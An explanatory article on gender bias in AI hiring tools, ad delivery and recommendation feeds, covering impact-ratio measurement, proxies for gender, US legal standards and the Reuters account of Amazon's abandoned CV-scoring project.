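# Gender bias in AI hiring tools and recommendation systems: the documented cases and their influence on public understanding

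## What these systems do and how gender bias in them is measured

A hiring tool or recommendation system is gender-biased when it gives women and men different results without a good reason. A CV screening tool scores, ranks or filters job applications, either before a human reads them or in place of a human reader. A recommendation system chooses which posts, jobs, people or products each user sees, and in what order. Both can produce gendered results without having anyone's gender as an input, because other details, such as the name of a women's college on a CV, can act as a proxy for it.

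Over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), and many of those employers buy them from the same few vendors.

### From job advert to interview

An employer who advertises online picks an audience, for example adults who live within fifty kilometres of a warehouse. The platform then selects who in that audience sees the advert, a step called ad delivery. Platforms tend to favour people who seem likely to click, so if men clicked more on similar adverts last year, men may see more of this one, even if the employer didn't ask for that. The same thing can happen when a job site recommends vacancies to a user based on what that user and similar users opened before. Bias at this stage is easy to miss because applicant counts leave out women who never saw the vacancy.

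Older CV-screening tools learn from past applications that people have rated, and pick up the patterns that predict those ratings. If the raters preferred men, the tool can learn that preference too. A large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text and can write and judge documents, needs no such ratings. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built a small pipeline to show how an employer might use one. They gave the model a job description, a CV and a transcript of the applicant's interview answers, and asked for a written summary followed by scores from 1 to 5, including an overall hiring recommendation. Any bias in such a pipeline comes from the model's general training or from its developer's later efforts to make it behave well, so it is hard to trace.

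Many employers add an assessment, such as an online game or a recorded video interview. A model scores the applicant's performance, and a cut-off separates "recommend" from "do not recommend". The score depends heavily on what the model treats as success. If a vendor trains the model on the employer's current staff and most of them are men, its standard for a good applicant will be based mostly on men.

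A person usually makes the final choice, but when thousands of people apply for a post, that person may look only at the applicants the software recommends. The software has less influence when there are fewer applicants. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work in which applicants from the bottom half of the ranking still reached the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time. A biased score therefore may not lead to a biased hire, and recruiters can also add bias of their own.

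### Feeds and shops

A social media feed or an online shop works in much the same way, but without a recruiter. The system first gathers candidate items, perhaps a few hundred posts or products out of millions. It then predicts the user's response to each one (a click, a reply, a purchase) and ranks the items by those predictions, together with whatever else the company wants to promote. The system uses what the user does next as data for later predictions.

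Gender can affect the results at any of these points. Candidate posts often come from accounts the user already follows, so men who mostly follow men will have mostly men's posts as candidates. Predictions are based on past behaviour, which differs between women and men partly because of taste and partly because of what earlier systems showed them. Predictions can also reinforce themselves, because a user who sees few posts about engineering has few chances to click on one, and the lack of clicks lowers the prediction further.

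Gender bias can affect a system's users or the people whose work it recommends. A system may show women and men different things, and it may also give less prominence to work by women, such as songs or books. Women's songs could be missing from the top of a list even if every user saw the same one.

The basic measure of differences between viewers is skew, the difference between the gender mix of the people who see an item and that of the people who could have seen it. If women make up half of an advert's possible audience and 35% of those who see it, the skew is 15 percentage points. Skew is not always wrong. Few people would object if a shop showed beard oil mainly to men, but more would object if the advert were for a job.

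### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of gender. A tool that marked down every CV headed "Ms" would be a clear example. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one gender without sufficient justification. A filter that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment doesn't use gender, but it would reject more women than men if more women had taken time off to raise children. The employer would then have to justify the filter.

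The rough American equivalents of direct and indirect discrimination are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment requires proof of intentional discrimination, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains, whereas direct discrimination in European law does not depend on motive. Intent is hard to prove in the case of software, which is one reason American debate about hiring algorithms relies so heavily on disparate impact.

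In a disparate-impact claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal ban on job discrimination, the claimant must first show that a particular selection procedure causes the unequal outcome. The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

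The usual measure of an unequal outcome is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a tool recommends or advances to the next stage. If a tool recommends 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for an engineering job, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.40, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67.

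Federal guidelines from 1978 set a threshold called the four-fifths rule. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The engineering tool falls below this threshold. The guidelines treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which broadly means producing evidence that it measures something important to the job.

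A ratio on its own can mislead when few people have applied, so researchers add a significance test. Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and the following quantity is at least 1.96:

$$z=\frac{s_m-s_w}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_m}+\frac{1}{n_w}\right)}}$$

In this formula, $s_m$ and $s_w$ are the selection rates for men and women, $n_m$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the overall selection rate. If the tool favoured neither gender, chance would still produce a gap large enough to reach the threshold, in one direction or the other, about one time in twenty. For the engineering job, $\hat{p}$ is 0.5 and $z$ is 2.83, well above the threshold. If only ten men and ten women had applied, and the tool had recommended six of the men and four of the women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but $z$ would be 0.89, too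 low to rule out chance.

Passing the four-fifths rule does not prove that a tool is fair, because with many applicants, a gap can be statistically significant even when the ratio is above 0.8. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the tool recommends 50% of the men and 45% of the women, the ratio is 0.9, but $z$ is about 7, so chance is not a credible explanation. The tool recommends 500 more men than women. Under the guidelines, differences that pass the rule may still count as adverse impact if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms.

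New York City's law on automated hiring tools uses the same calculation. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) also covers tools that give scores instead of yes-or-no answers. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample, and divides the rates as before. In the rule's hypothetical example of a "culture fit" score, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.82.

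An employer may interview only the top few per cent of applicants, where the ratio can be quite different from the ratio at the median. When Gaebler and colleagues had an LLM score 801 real applicants for teaching jobs, women and men met the cutoff at nearly the same rate if a score of 3 or 4 was enough. Women met it at a higher rate if only a 5 counted, though the sample was too small for a precise estimate. The city sets no minimum ratio, and employers have no legal obligation to act on a poor one.

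The federal threshold may soon be withdrawn. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, and the claimant must identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal outcomes. The National Law Review notes that the opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. The commission also plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and by October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The statute is unchanged, and Ogletree Deakins points out that private claimants and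 state agencies can still enforce it.

### An average that hides bias

Now add a nursing job to the engineering example, with the figures reversed.

| Job | Recommendations for men | Recommendations for women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (women) |
| Nursing | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (men) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

The tool appears unbiased when results for the two jobs are pooled. Within each job, however, it fails the four-fifths rule, and the gap is statistically significant in both. Its bias against men applying for nursing jobs does not help women applying for engineering jobs.

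This problem can arise in real audits. The New York rule's illustration pools data that a vendor collected from several employers. The tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.979. These totals don't show whether each employer's version of the tool selected men and women at similar rates. Bommasani and colleagues object to the city's example for this reason. They want auditors to compute the ratio separately for each position, which is how they read the federal guidelines. In the vendor records they studied, this revealed racial disparities that the pooled figures had hidden.

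Pooling can also produce a gap between women and men when no single employer has one. Suppose a warehouse accepts 80% of its applicants and a museum accepts 20%, with the same rates for women and men. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the warehouse, and 20 men and 80 women apply to the museum, then 68 of the 100 men are accepted and 32 of the 100 women, a pooled ratio of 0.47.

Splitting the data leaves smaller samples and requires more tests, which produce more false alarms. Among 1,000 perfectly fair jobs, about 50 would cross the 1.96 threshold by chance. Bommasani and colleagues correct statistically for the repeated testing and leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. Small samples are also a problem when auditors break gender down by ethnicity, as New York requires. In the "culture fit" example, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.82 and Asian women have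 one of 0.33, but the sample includes only twelve Asian women.

### Identical applicants, real groups and stereotyped content

An impact ratio compares groups of real applicants, who may differ in experience or qualifications. Women got the top score more often in the teaching data, but the model may have favoured them or the women who applied may have been stronger candidates. To separate the two explanations, Gaebler and colleagues ran a correspondence experiment, which submits otherwise identical applications under different names and compares the responses. They made eight versions of each real application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, changing names, pronouns and titles but not the work history. The LLMs they tested, all now more than two years old, still gave the women's versions moderately higher scores, which differences in qualifications cannot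 explain.

A tool that deleted names and pronouns before scoring would pass a name-swapping test, yet it could still mark women down through proxies. Gaebler and colleagues tested this kind of blinding and found that the LLMs could accurately infer gender from the rest of the application, and that the impact ratios hardly changed. A tool can therefore show unequal treatment of otherwise identical applicants without unequal results across real groups, or the reverse. Roughly, a correspondence experiment is relevant to direct discrimination and an impact ratio to indirect discrimination.

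These systems can also produce stereotyped content, such as an LLM-drafted job description that uses "he" for the manager and "she" for the assistant, or image search results for "nurse" that show only women. Any harm comes from the content's effect on what people expect of women and men, rather than from rejecting an applicant directly. Researchers can count the pronouns or pictures and test whether seeing them changes how people think, but a count of stereotyped pictures is not evidence that anyone lost a job.

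### What each kind of evidence can answer

What researchers can find out depends largely on their access. Bommasani and colleagues list some of the gaps in hiring research. Researchers studying a single employer cannot follow rejected applicants to other firms. Those who send fictitious CVs to employers can count the replies but cannot see how an algorithm affected them, and testing the algorithm alone does not show what happened once employers used it. On social media and shopping platforms, outside researchers often resort to sock-puppet audits, in which they run artificial user accounts and record what the platform shows each one.

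| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory or simulation | Could this design produce a gendered result? | Whether any real product does |
| Press report | What do insiders say happened in a company that published nothing? | Size of the effect; outsiders cannot repeat the test |
| Correspondence experiment on a model | Does a sign of gender change the score when all else is equal? | Results in actual use; proxies that the test leaves untouched |
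| Records from a system in use | Did women and men get different results? | The cause; people who never applied |
| Outside audit of a platform | What does the platform show to different accounts or audiences? | Which part of the system is responsible; whether artificial accounts resemble real users |
| User test or survey | How do people react to a biased result, or judge it? | Whether they would do the same outside the study |

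## How gendered results arise when gender is not an input

When gender is not an input, gendered results can come from the past decisions a system learned from, from ordinary written language, from what other advertisers will pay, or from the clicks of earlier users.

### Past decisions and proxies

Suppose a company has 1,000 old CVs and a record of whom it hired (all figures here are invented). It wants a model that predicts, from the words on a CV, whether the company would hire the applicant. The word "women's", as in "women's chess club", appears on 100 of the women's CVs and on none of the men's.

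| Group of CVs | Number | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Women's | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| With the word "women's" | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Without the word | 900 | 170 | 18.9% |

The model has no gender field, but applicants with the word on their CVs got a job 10% of the time and the rest 18.9% of the time. Marking the word down therefore makes the model's predictions more accurate. (An Amazon tool marked down the same word, according to the press report that Goodman (2018) discusses in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*.)

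The word made no difference to anyone's chances. The 100 women without it were also hired at a rate of 10%, so it predicts rejection only because it indicates that an applicant is a woman. The word would not improve the predictions of a model that included gender, but a model without gender penalizes the word instead.

A cut-off can widen the gap. If the company interviews only applicants with a predicted hiring rate above 15%, a model that relies on this word alone rejects all 100 women who used it, including the ten whom recruiters had hired.

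A model learns to predict outcomes called labels, which training treats as correct. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) gave the EEOC the example of an employer that had consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges. A model trained on those decisions could learn to reject them too. Performance ratings are also biased labels if managers have underrated women. Barocas and Selbst also pointed out that if few women have held a job, the qualities that distinguish the successful ones have little influence on what the model learns.

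### What is left after deletion

Even if the company deleted "women's" from every CV, another word could still act as a proxy for gender. For example, "netball" might appear on the CVs of 60 women, six of whom were hired, and 20 men, four of whom were hired. Those 80 applicants would have a hiring rate of 12.5%, against 18.5% for everyone else. "Netball" would be a weaker proxy than "women's", but it would still improve the predictions.

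Weak clues to gender also add up. If three details are each twice as common on women's CVs as on men's, and occur independently, each one doubles the odds that a CV is a woman's. Those odds start at 200 to 800, or 1 to 4, so a CV with all three details is twice as likely to be a woman's as a man's. Applicants with such CVs have an expected hiring rate of 13.3%, compared with 18% for all applicants. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that denying a model the most intuitive proxies simply causes it to find less intuitive ones.

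In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) examined how much an employer would have to delete from CVs to hide gender, using 709,000 CVs from applicants to eight American IT firms. They paired men's and women's CVs with similar experience, degrees and skills, so that occupation alone would not reveal gender, and trained models to tell the two apart. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random woman's CV as more likely to be a woman's than a random man's. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

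| Deleted from the CVs | Type of model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words, such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same items | Language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most telling words | Language model | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most telling words | Language model | 0.54 |

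Some of the words that suggested a candidate's gender are easy to guess, such as "ballet" and "Wellesley" (a women's college) for women, or "scout" and "forklift" for men. Others look like ordinary CV language, such as "collaboratively" for women and "aggressively" for men.

Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a screening model to predict which applicants got a callback. They could delete words until the gender score fell to about 0.7 before the screening model got worse. This is encouraging for employers who want to remove some of the gender signal, but Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the gender model after each round of deletions. A retrained model might have predicted gender better from the remaining words. They also judged the screening model by its agreement with recruiters' past callbacks. If those recruiters favoured men, some of the drop in measured performance may have come from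 removing that bias.

Software can add proxies for gender that the applicant never wrote. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to write German CVs from 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles, each paired with 40 different names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier still recovered the gender of the original name for 83% of the CVs by GPT-4o-mini and 88% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, against 50% by guessing. The main clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. GPT-4o-mini tended to write a form of *Fachmann* for men, and this stayed distinctive even after the researchers had merged it with its feminine form. Merging *Fachkraft* with the other two would remove that clue, but only if someone had noticed it. The researchers did not test whether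 any screening tool would act on the difference, and they describe such leakage as a precondition for bias, not as proof of it.

Proxies can take forms other than words. Bommasani and colleagues found racial disparities in scores from online games, even though the games contain no overt demographic information and the vendor had tried to remove bias from its models.

### Associations learned from text

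A model can also pick up ideas about women's and men's jobs without learning from any employer's decisions. Much of the early evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists, so if people often write "she" in sentences about nurses, "nurse" ends up close to "she". Researchers can measure the gender association of a word $w$ as

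$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{f\in F}\cos(w,f)-\operatorname{mean}_{m\in M}\cos(w,m)$$

where $F$ is a set of female words such as "she" and "woman", $M$ is a set of male words, and $\cos$ measures how similar two lists of numbers are. To take invented values, if "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.45 to the female words and 0.30 to the male ones, its score is +0.15. If "engineer" has 0.25 and 0.40, its score is −0.15.

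In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) applied this kind of test to an embedding trained on ordinary web text. They found a range of biases that psychologists had already found in people, including associations between gender and careers. Occupations whose names the embedding associated more strongly with women tended to have a larger share of women in US labour statistics, as *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) recounts.

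In at least one word embedding, the gender associations of occupations appeared to follow what people think about jobs more closely than who does them. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared these associations with women's actual share of each occupation and with people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female it was. When both were included in the same analysis, the ratings still predicted the associations, but the actual shares did not.

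These associations could affect applicants when a tool compares the embeddings (numerical representations) of a CV and a job description. Parasurama and Sedoc point out that a description in masculine language may match men's CVs better. In the CVs they studied, a well-known method for removing gender from embeddings did little to hide it, lowering the AUROC for predicting gender only from 0.68 to 0.67.

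This research is now mainly of historical interest, since many tools use LLMs. LLMs learn from similar text, but developers then train them further, partly to correct such bias. The LLMs that Gaebler and colleagues tested favoured women, so stereotypes in the training text do not determine which gender a finished model will favour.

### Competition in an advert auction

An advertiser can treat everyone the same and still reach mostly men, because the price of reaching someone depends on which other advertisers want to reach them. When a person opens a page, the platform holds an auction for the advert space. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019) explain in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* that the platform bids on each advertiser's behalf, within a set budget. In the simplest version, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

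A job advert can reach more men than women even when the employer bids the same amount for both, because other advertisers may bid more for women. Suppose 1,000 views by men and 1,000 by women are auctioned, and an employer bids 5 cents for each view. A cosmetics company bids 8 cents for 600 of the women's views, and the highest rival bid for every other view is 4 cents. The employer wins all 1,000 of the men's views but only 400 of the women's, so women account for 29% of the advert's views, although they accounted for half of those auctioned. The cosmetics company had no interest in who saw the job advert. Corpus and Koenecke report that Lambrecht and Tucker gave this explanation for a science-careers advert that reached more men than women.

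*Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* (2019) points out that if the employer runs separate campaigns for women and men with equal budgets, the campaigns will get equal numbers of views only when both groups cost the same to reach. At invented prices of $40 per thousand views by men and $50 per thousand by women, spending $200 on each campaign buys 5,000 views by men and 4,000 by women.

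For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that used Google search adverts to promote help for small businesses. In a campaign designed to get as many clicks as possible, men accounted for 55% of views among people whose gender Google had inferred. The researchers then ran separate campaigns for women and men. Spending was almost exactly equal, but men still accounted for 52% of views because women cost more to reach. US employers cannot use this remedy for job adverts, because the platforms bar US advertisers from targeting by gender in employment, housing and credit.

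The agency's results also depended on what it asked Google to maximise. A second campaign with the same adverts, keywords and average daily budget aimed for further clicks on the agency's website, and men made up slightly less than half of its views. Corpus and Koenecke could not observe the inner workings of Google's auction, so they cannot say how much of either result came from competition and how much from predictions about who would respond.

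### Ranking by predicted response

A small difference in response can grow when a feed uses each round of reactions to decide how many views each post gets next. In an invented example, 5% of viewers react to post A and 4% react to post B. The feed gives out 2,000 views per round. It splits the first 2,000 equally between the posts, then divides each later batch in proportion to the reactions in the previous round.

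| Rounds completed | Next audience for A | Next audience for B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1,111 | 889 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1,220 | 780 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1,323 | 677 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1,419 | 581 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 1,506 | 494 | 3.05 |

Each round multiplies the ratio by 5/4, so after five rounds it is $(5/4)^5$, or about 3.05. A difference of one percentage point has grown into a threefold difference in audience, though neither post has changed.

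Suppose that a man wrote post A and a woman wrote post B. The 5% and 4% could reflect the mix of men and women who saw the posts, rather than a general preference for the man's post. If women and men each react to 6% of posts by their own gender and 3% of posts by the other, an audience that is two-thirds men will give those rates. An audience with equal numbers of women and men would give both posts 4.5%, so there would be no gap to amplify.

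Real feeds are more complicated because posts get old and platforms mix in new material. Still, the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes the same pattern of top items getting more traffic, which raises their rank again. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026) found that earlier exposure predicted later clicks and earlier clicks predicted later exposure. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but a user's steady interest in one subject could produce the same figures.

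The feedback loop can also serve one group of users worse than another. In the simulations in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), women were the minority of users, and the system drifted further from their original preferences than from men's under every algorithm tested. One partial remedy is to show people a wider range of items when the system can't reliably predict what they will like. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), this can improve the predictions and distribute exposure more fairly.

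### Would removing gender make the results fair?

The argument for removing gender is that a system with no information about gender cannot treat women and men differently. Proponents reason that deleting the gender field, names and pronouns removes that information, so the system will treat women and men alike, as fairness requires.

If a hiring or recommendation system has no information about gender, including anything statistically related to it, its results can differ between women and men only by chance. But removing gender as an input does not remove all of that information. The rest of a CV still contains some, and in an ad auction or a feed, more comes from other advertisers' bids and other users' clicks, which an employer cannot delete.

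Removing gender from a model's inputs can introduce an error. In an invented example, an employer's past staff include 80 men and 40 women who had taken a career break. Of these, 24 men (30%) and 24 women (60%) did well in the job. Among staff who had not taken a break, 60% of both men and women did well, so a break predicts worse performance only for men. A model without gender as an input has to combine the two groups. Because 48 of the 120 people who took a break did well, it predicts a 40% chance of success for all of them, which is 20 percentage points too low for the women.

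Finding and correcting a gender gap also requires gender data. The Danish job site Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, so *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) had to infer it from first names to measure bias. Celis and colleagues designed an auction that adjusts bids according to the viewer's gender to keep each advertiser's audience within a set gender balance. In simulations with Yahoo bidding data, it cost the platform less than 5% of its revenue. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, calls it a paradox that avoiding disparate treatment means ignoring gender while avoiding disparate impact means taking it into account. Cofone proposes altering the training data instead of just blocking part of it.

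Deleting gendered details from a CV can still stop a recruiter or a model from reacting to a name. It also made gender harder to predict in the CVs that Parasurama and Sedoc studied, but it can't guarantee equal results.

### When a gap reflects real choices

Defenders of these systems can argue that some gaps are not bias, because women and men apply for different jobs, have different work histories and click on different things. If fewer women want a job on an oil rig, a platform that shows the advert to fewer women may be predicting their interest correctly, and forcing an equal split would waste the employer's money.

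American law does not handle this reply well. Barocas and Selbst distinguish models that discriminate because they are inaccurate from models that are "too good", which accurately predict something the employer has a legitimate reason to want but rely on an unevenly distributed trait to do it. Their example is Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and work. Evolv dropped it because distance can be closely related to race in segregated cities, but other companies kept using it. An accurate model is harder to challenge than an inaccurate one, because if it predicts a job-related trait, it would probably count as valid under the 1978 guidelines. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion requires even less of employers.

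Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) traces the difficulty to a conflict between two theories of what discrimination law is for. Anticlassification holds that decisions should not depend on traits such as gender. Antisubordination holds that the law should stop decisions from keeping disadvantaged groups at a disadvantage. A tool that ignores gender but reproduces an old gap between men and women may satisfy the first theory but not the second.

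Whether a particular gap reflects real differences is partly a factual question, but companies usually lack the data to answer it. An employer knows how well its staff perform, but not how well the people it rejected would have done. To find out, it could hire a small random share of applicants regardless of score, and later compare women and men who had the same score. If 70% of the women who scored 60 met their sales targets, but only 55% of the men with that score did, the tool would be underrating women. If the rates were equal at every score, the tool would be equally accurate for both, and a gap in average scores would reflect a difference in whatever the sales targets measure. Even then, the employer would need to check that managers had not given men the easier customers.

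The platform could show an advert to equal-sized random samples of women and men. If 2% of each group applied, a lack of interest among women could not explain the skew. If 2% of the men and 1% of the women applied, the prediction that women are less interested would have some basis, though the wording of the advert might be putting them off. For a feed, the platform could show posts in random order to some users and compare their reactions.

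A short test of this kind measures what people want now, including any tastes they acquired from the system. To find out how much the system shaped those tastes, researchers would have to vary what people see for months and then check whether their clicks changed.

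## The Amazon CV-scoring project as Reuters reported it

The best-known case of a hiring tool that learned to mark women down comes from a single news report. Reuters published *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) on 10 October 2018. The article described an experimental CV screening project at Amazon and relied on five anonymous people familiar with it. Almost everything publicly known about the project comes from them.

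### From launch to shutdown

The team began work in 2014 at Amazon's engineering hub in Edinburgh and grew to about a dozen people. Amazon was about to hire on a huge scale, and its global headcount more than tripled to 575,700 between June 2015 and the time of the report. One of Dastin's sources called the project a "holy grail" and said managers wanted to feed in 100 CVs, get back the top five and hire those people.

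The software gave candidates between one and five stars, much as Amazon's shoppers rate products. It used 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location. The team taught each model to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The models learned from patterns in CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. Dastin put this down to male dominance across the technology industry. A graphic in his report notes that Amazon does not disclose the gender breakdown of its technical workforce, so its figures can't be used to confirm male dominance among its own engineers.

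By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also marked down graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name.

The models gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as the ability to write code in various languages. If nearly every applicant lists the same programming language, it cannot help a model tell them apart, so the model has to rely on things that vary more, including how people write. According to one source, the models favoured candidates who used verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

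Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found. Each model still contained tens of thousands of other terms, any of which might act as a proxy for gender. The sources told Dastin that the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates, but did not report that the edited models did so. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, at least a year after it noticed the problem.

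### Poor recommendations for everyone

Besides showing gender bias, the software often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs because of problems with the underlying data, according to the sources. Dastin reports that Amazon shut the project down because executives had lost hope for it and the technology was returning results almost at random. Bias may have contributed to that loss of hope, but Dastin does not say that Amazon closed the project because of bias alone.

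Completely random results would have treated women and men alike, so "almost at random" presumably refers to how well the software picked qualified people. Software that does this badly can still consistently mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

The sources did not explain what was wrong with the data. The models may have had too many terms and too few CVs for each job and location. Suppose a company hires 20% of applicants, and 10,000 of the terms in a model each appear on just five old CVs. Even if a term has nothing to do with the job, there is about a 6% chance that the company hired at least three of the five people who used it. Nearly 600 terms would therefore seem to at least triple an applicant's chances, just by luck. The model would recommend new applicants who used those terms, whether or not they could do the work.

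The poor recommendations also matter legally, because an employer could hardly defend a tool that picks people almost at random as job-related.

### Did recruiters use the scores?

Dastin's sources said Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires, but never relied solely on its rankings. Amazon denied that its recruiters had ever used the tool "to evaluate candidates". It gave no further details, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

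| Question | The unnamed sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tool mark women down? | Yes, for software developer and other technical jobs | Declined to comment on the technology's challenges |
| Did recruiters see its recommendations? | Yes, when searching for new hires | Did not dispute it |
| Did recruiters use it to judge candidates? | They never relied solely on the rankings | No |
| Why did the project end? | Executives lost hope; results were almost random | Gave no explanation |

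Amazon's denial seems to have come after the story first went out. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) appears to be an early version of the Reuters text. In it, Amazon declined to comment on the recruiting engine and said only that it was committed to workplace diversity and equality. *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (Meyer, 2018) added the denial in an update, and Gizmodo's *Amazon’s Secret AI Hiring Tool Reportedly ‘Penalized’ Resumes With the Word ‘Women’s’* quotes the same one-sentence denial from a spokesperson.

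The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Dastin describes the software both as a tool for reviewing job applicants' CVs and as a tool for crawling the web to find people worth recruiting. If recruiters used it mainly to find people who had not applied, Amazon could say that it had never evaluated "candidates" with it. Recruiters might also have seen the rankings and ignored them, or either the denial or the sources may be wrong. Amazon has not said enough to show which explanation is right.

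The difference affects who could have been harmed. A woman who applied and got two stars might have lost an interview, while a woman whose profile the software found online and ranked low would never have heard from Amazon and would have had no rejection to complain about. "Never relied solely" is also compatible with heavy reliance on the rankings, since a recruiter who reads only the top twenty CVs is still using judgement, but only on those twenty. Dastin does not say how many recruiters saw the recommendations, for which jobs, or whether they saw them before or after Amazon edited the programs.

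### What the models may have learned from

Dastin says that the models learned from past CVs but doesn't say what they learned to predict. Commentators have supplied different answers. In *Is AI Sexist?*, Mustafaraj (2018) assumes that Amazon gave the software examples of both hired and rejected applicants so that it could learn what success looked like. Goodman describes software that looked for CVs resembling those of Amazon's existing engineers.

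These designs can go wrong for different reasons. Suppose a company has 1,000 old CVs, 800 from men and 200 from women, and half of the women used the word "women's". This time the company hired 20% of both men and women, and applicants who used the word did as well as everyone else. A model trained to separate hired from rejected applicants would have no basis for marking the word down, even though most of the CVs came from men.

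A model that scores applicants by their resemblance to the company's past hires could still penalize the word "women's", even if the company had hired women and men at the same rate. Suppose the word appears on 10% of the hired applicants' CVs, and the model compares these with a large collection of CVs from the web. If half of the CVs in the collection belong to women, and half of those include the word, it appears on 25% of the collection. Because the word is less common among the company's hires, the model would give a lower score to an applicant whose CV included it.

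Dastin's explanation, that most of the CVs came from men, fits the second design better. Under the first, women would also need to have succeeded less often than men in the past, whether because recruiters were biased or for some other reason. Amazon's recruiters may have discriminated against women, but the case is weak evidence that they did, because the reported facts can be explained without it.

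### How strong the evidence is

Five sources is a good number for a news story about a secret project, and the details are specific. Amazon had an opportunity to deny that the software had marked women down, but denied only that recruiters had used it to evaluate candidates. But Dastin does not say whether the five people belonged to the team or had seen the models themselves, and some details come from only one of them.

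The mechanism they described is plausible. The penalty for women's colleges matches the warning that Barocas and Selbst gave the EEOC in 2015, the year Amazon reportedly noticed the problem. The favoured verbs fit what Parasurama and Sedoc later found in real CVs. Dastin does not say whether Amazon's models had gender as an input, but the models could have learned the reported penalties without it.

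The size of the effect is unknown because Amazon has published no model, training data or error rate. The word "women's" might have lowered a score from 4.1 stars to 4.0, or from five stars to one. Nobody outside the company can calculate an impact ratio, because Amazon has not published selection rates for women and men. It is also unclear how many of the 500 models had the problem, or how Amazon discovered it. Scoring the same CVs with and without "women's" would have measured the penalty for that word directly, but Amazon has not released results from any such test.

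The Reuters report also gives no figures for how biased the software or human recruiters were, so the two can't be compared. IMD's *Amazon's sexist hiring algorithm could still be better than a human*, a commentary from a Swiss business school, raises the possibility that the recruiters were more biased. That could be true, but the software's poor choice of candidates would still have been a reason to abandon it.

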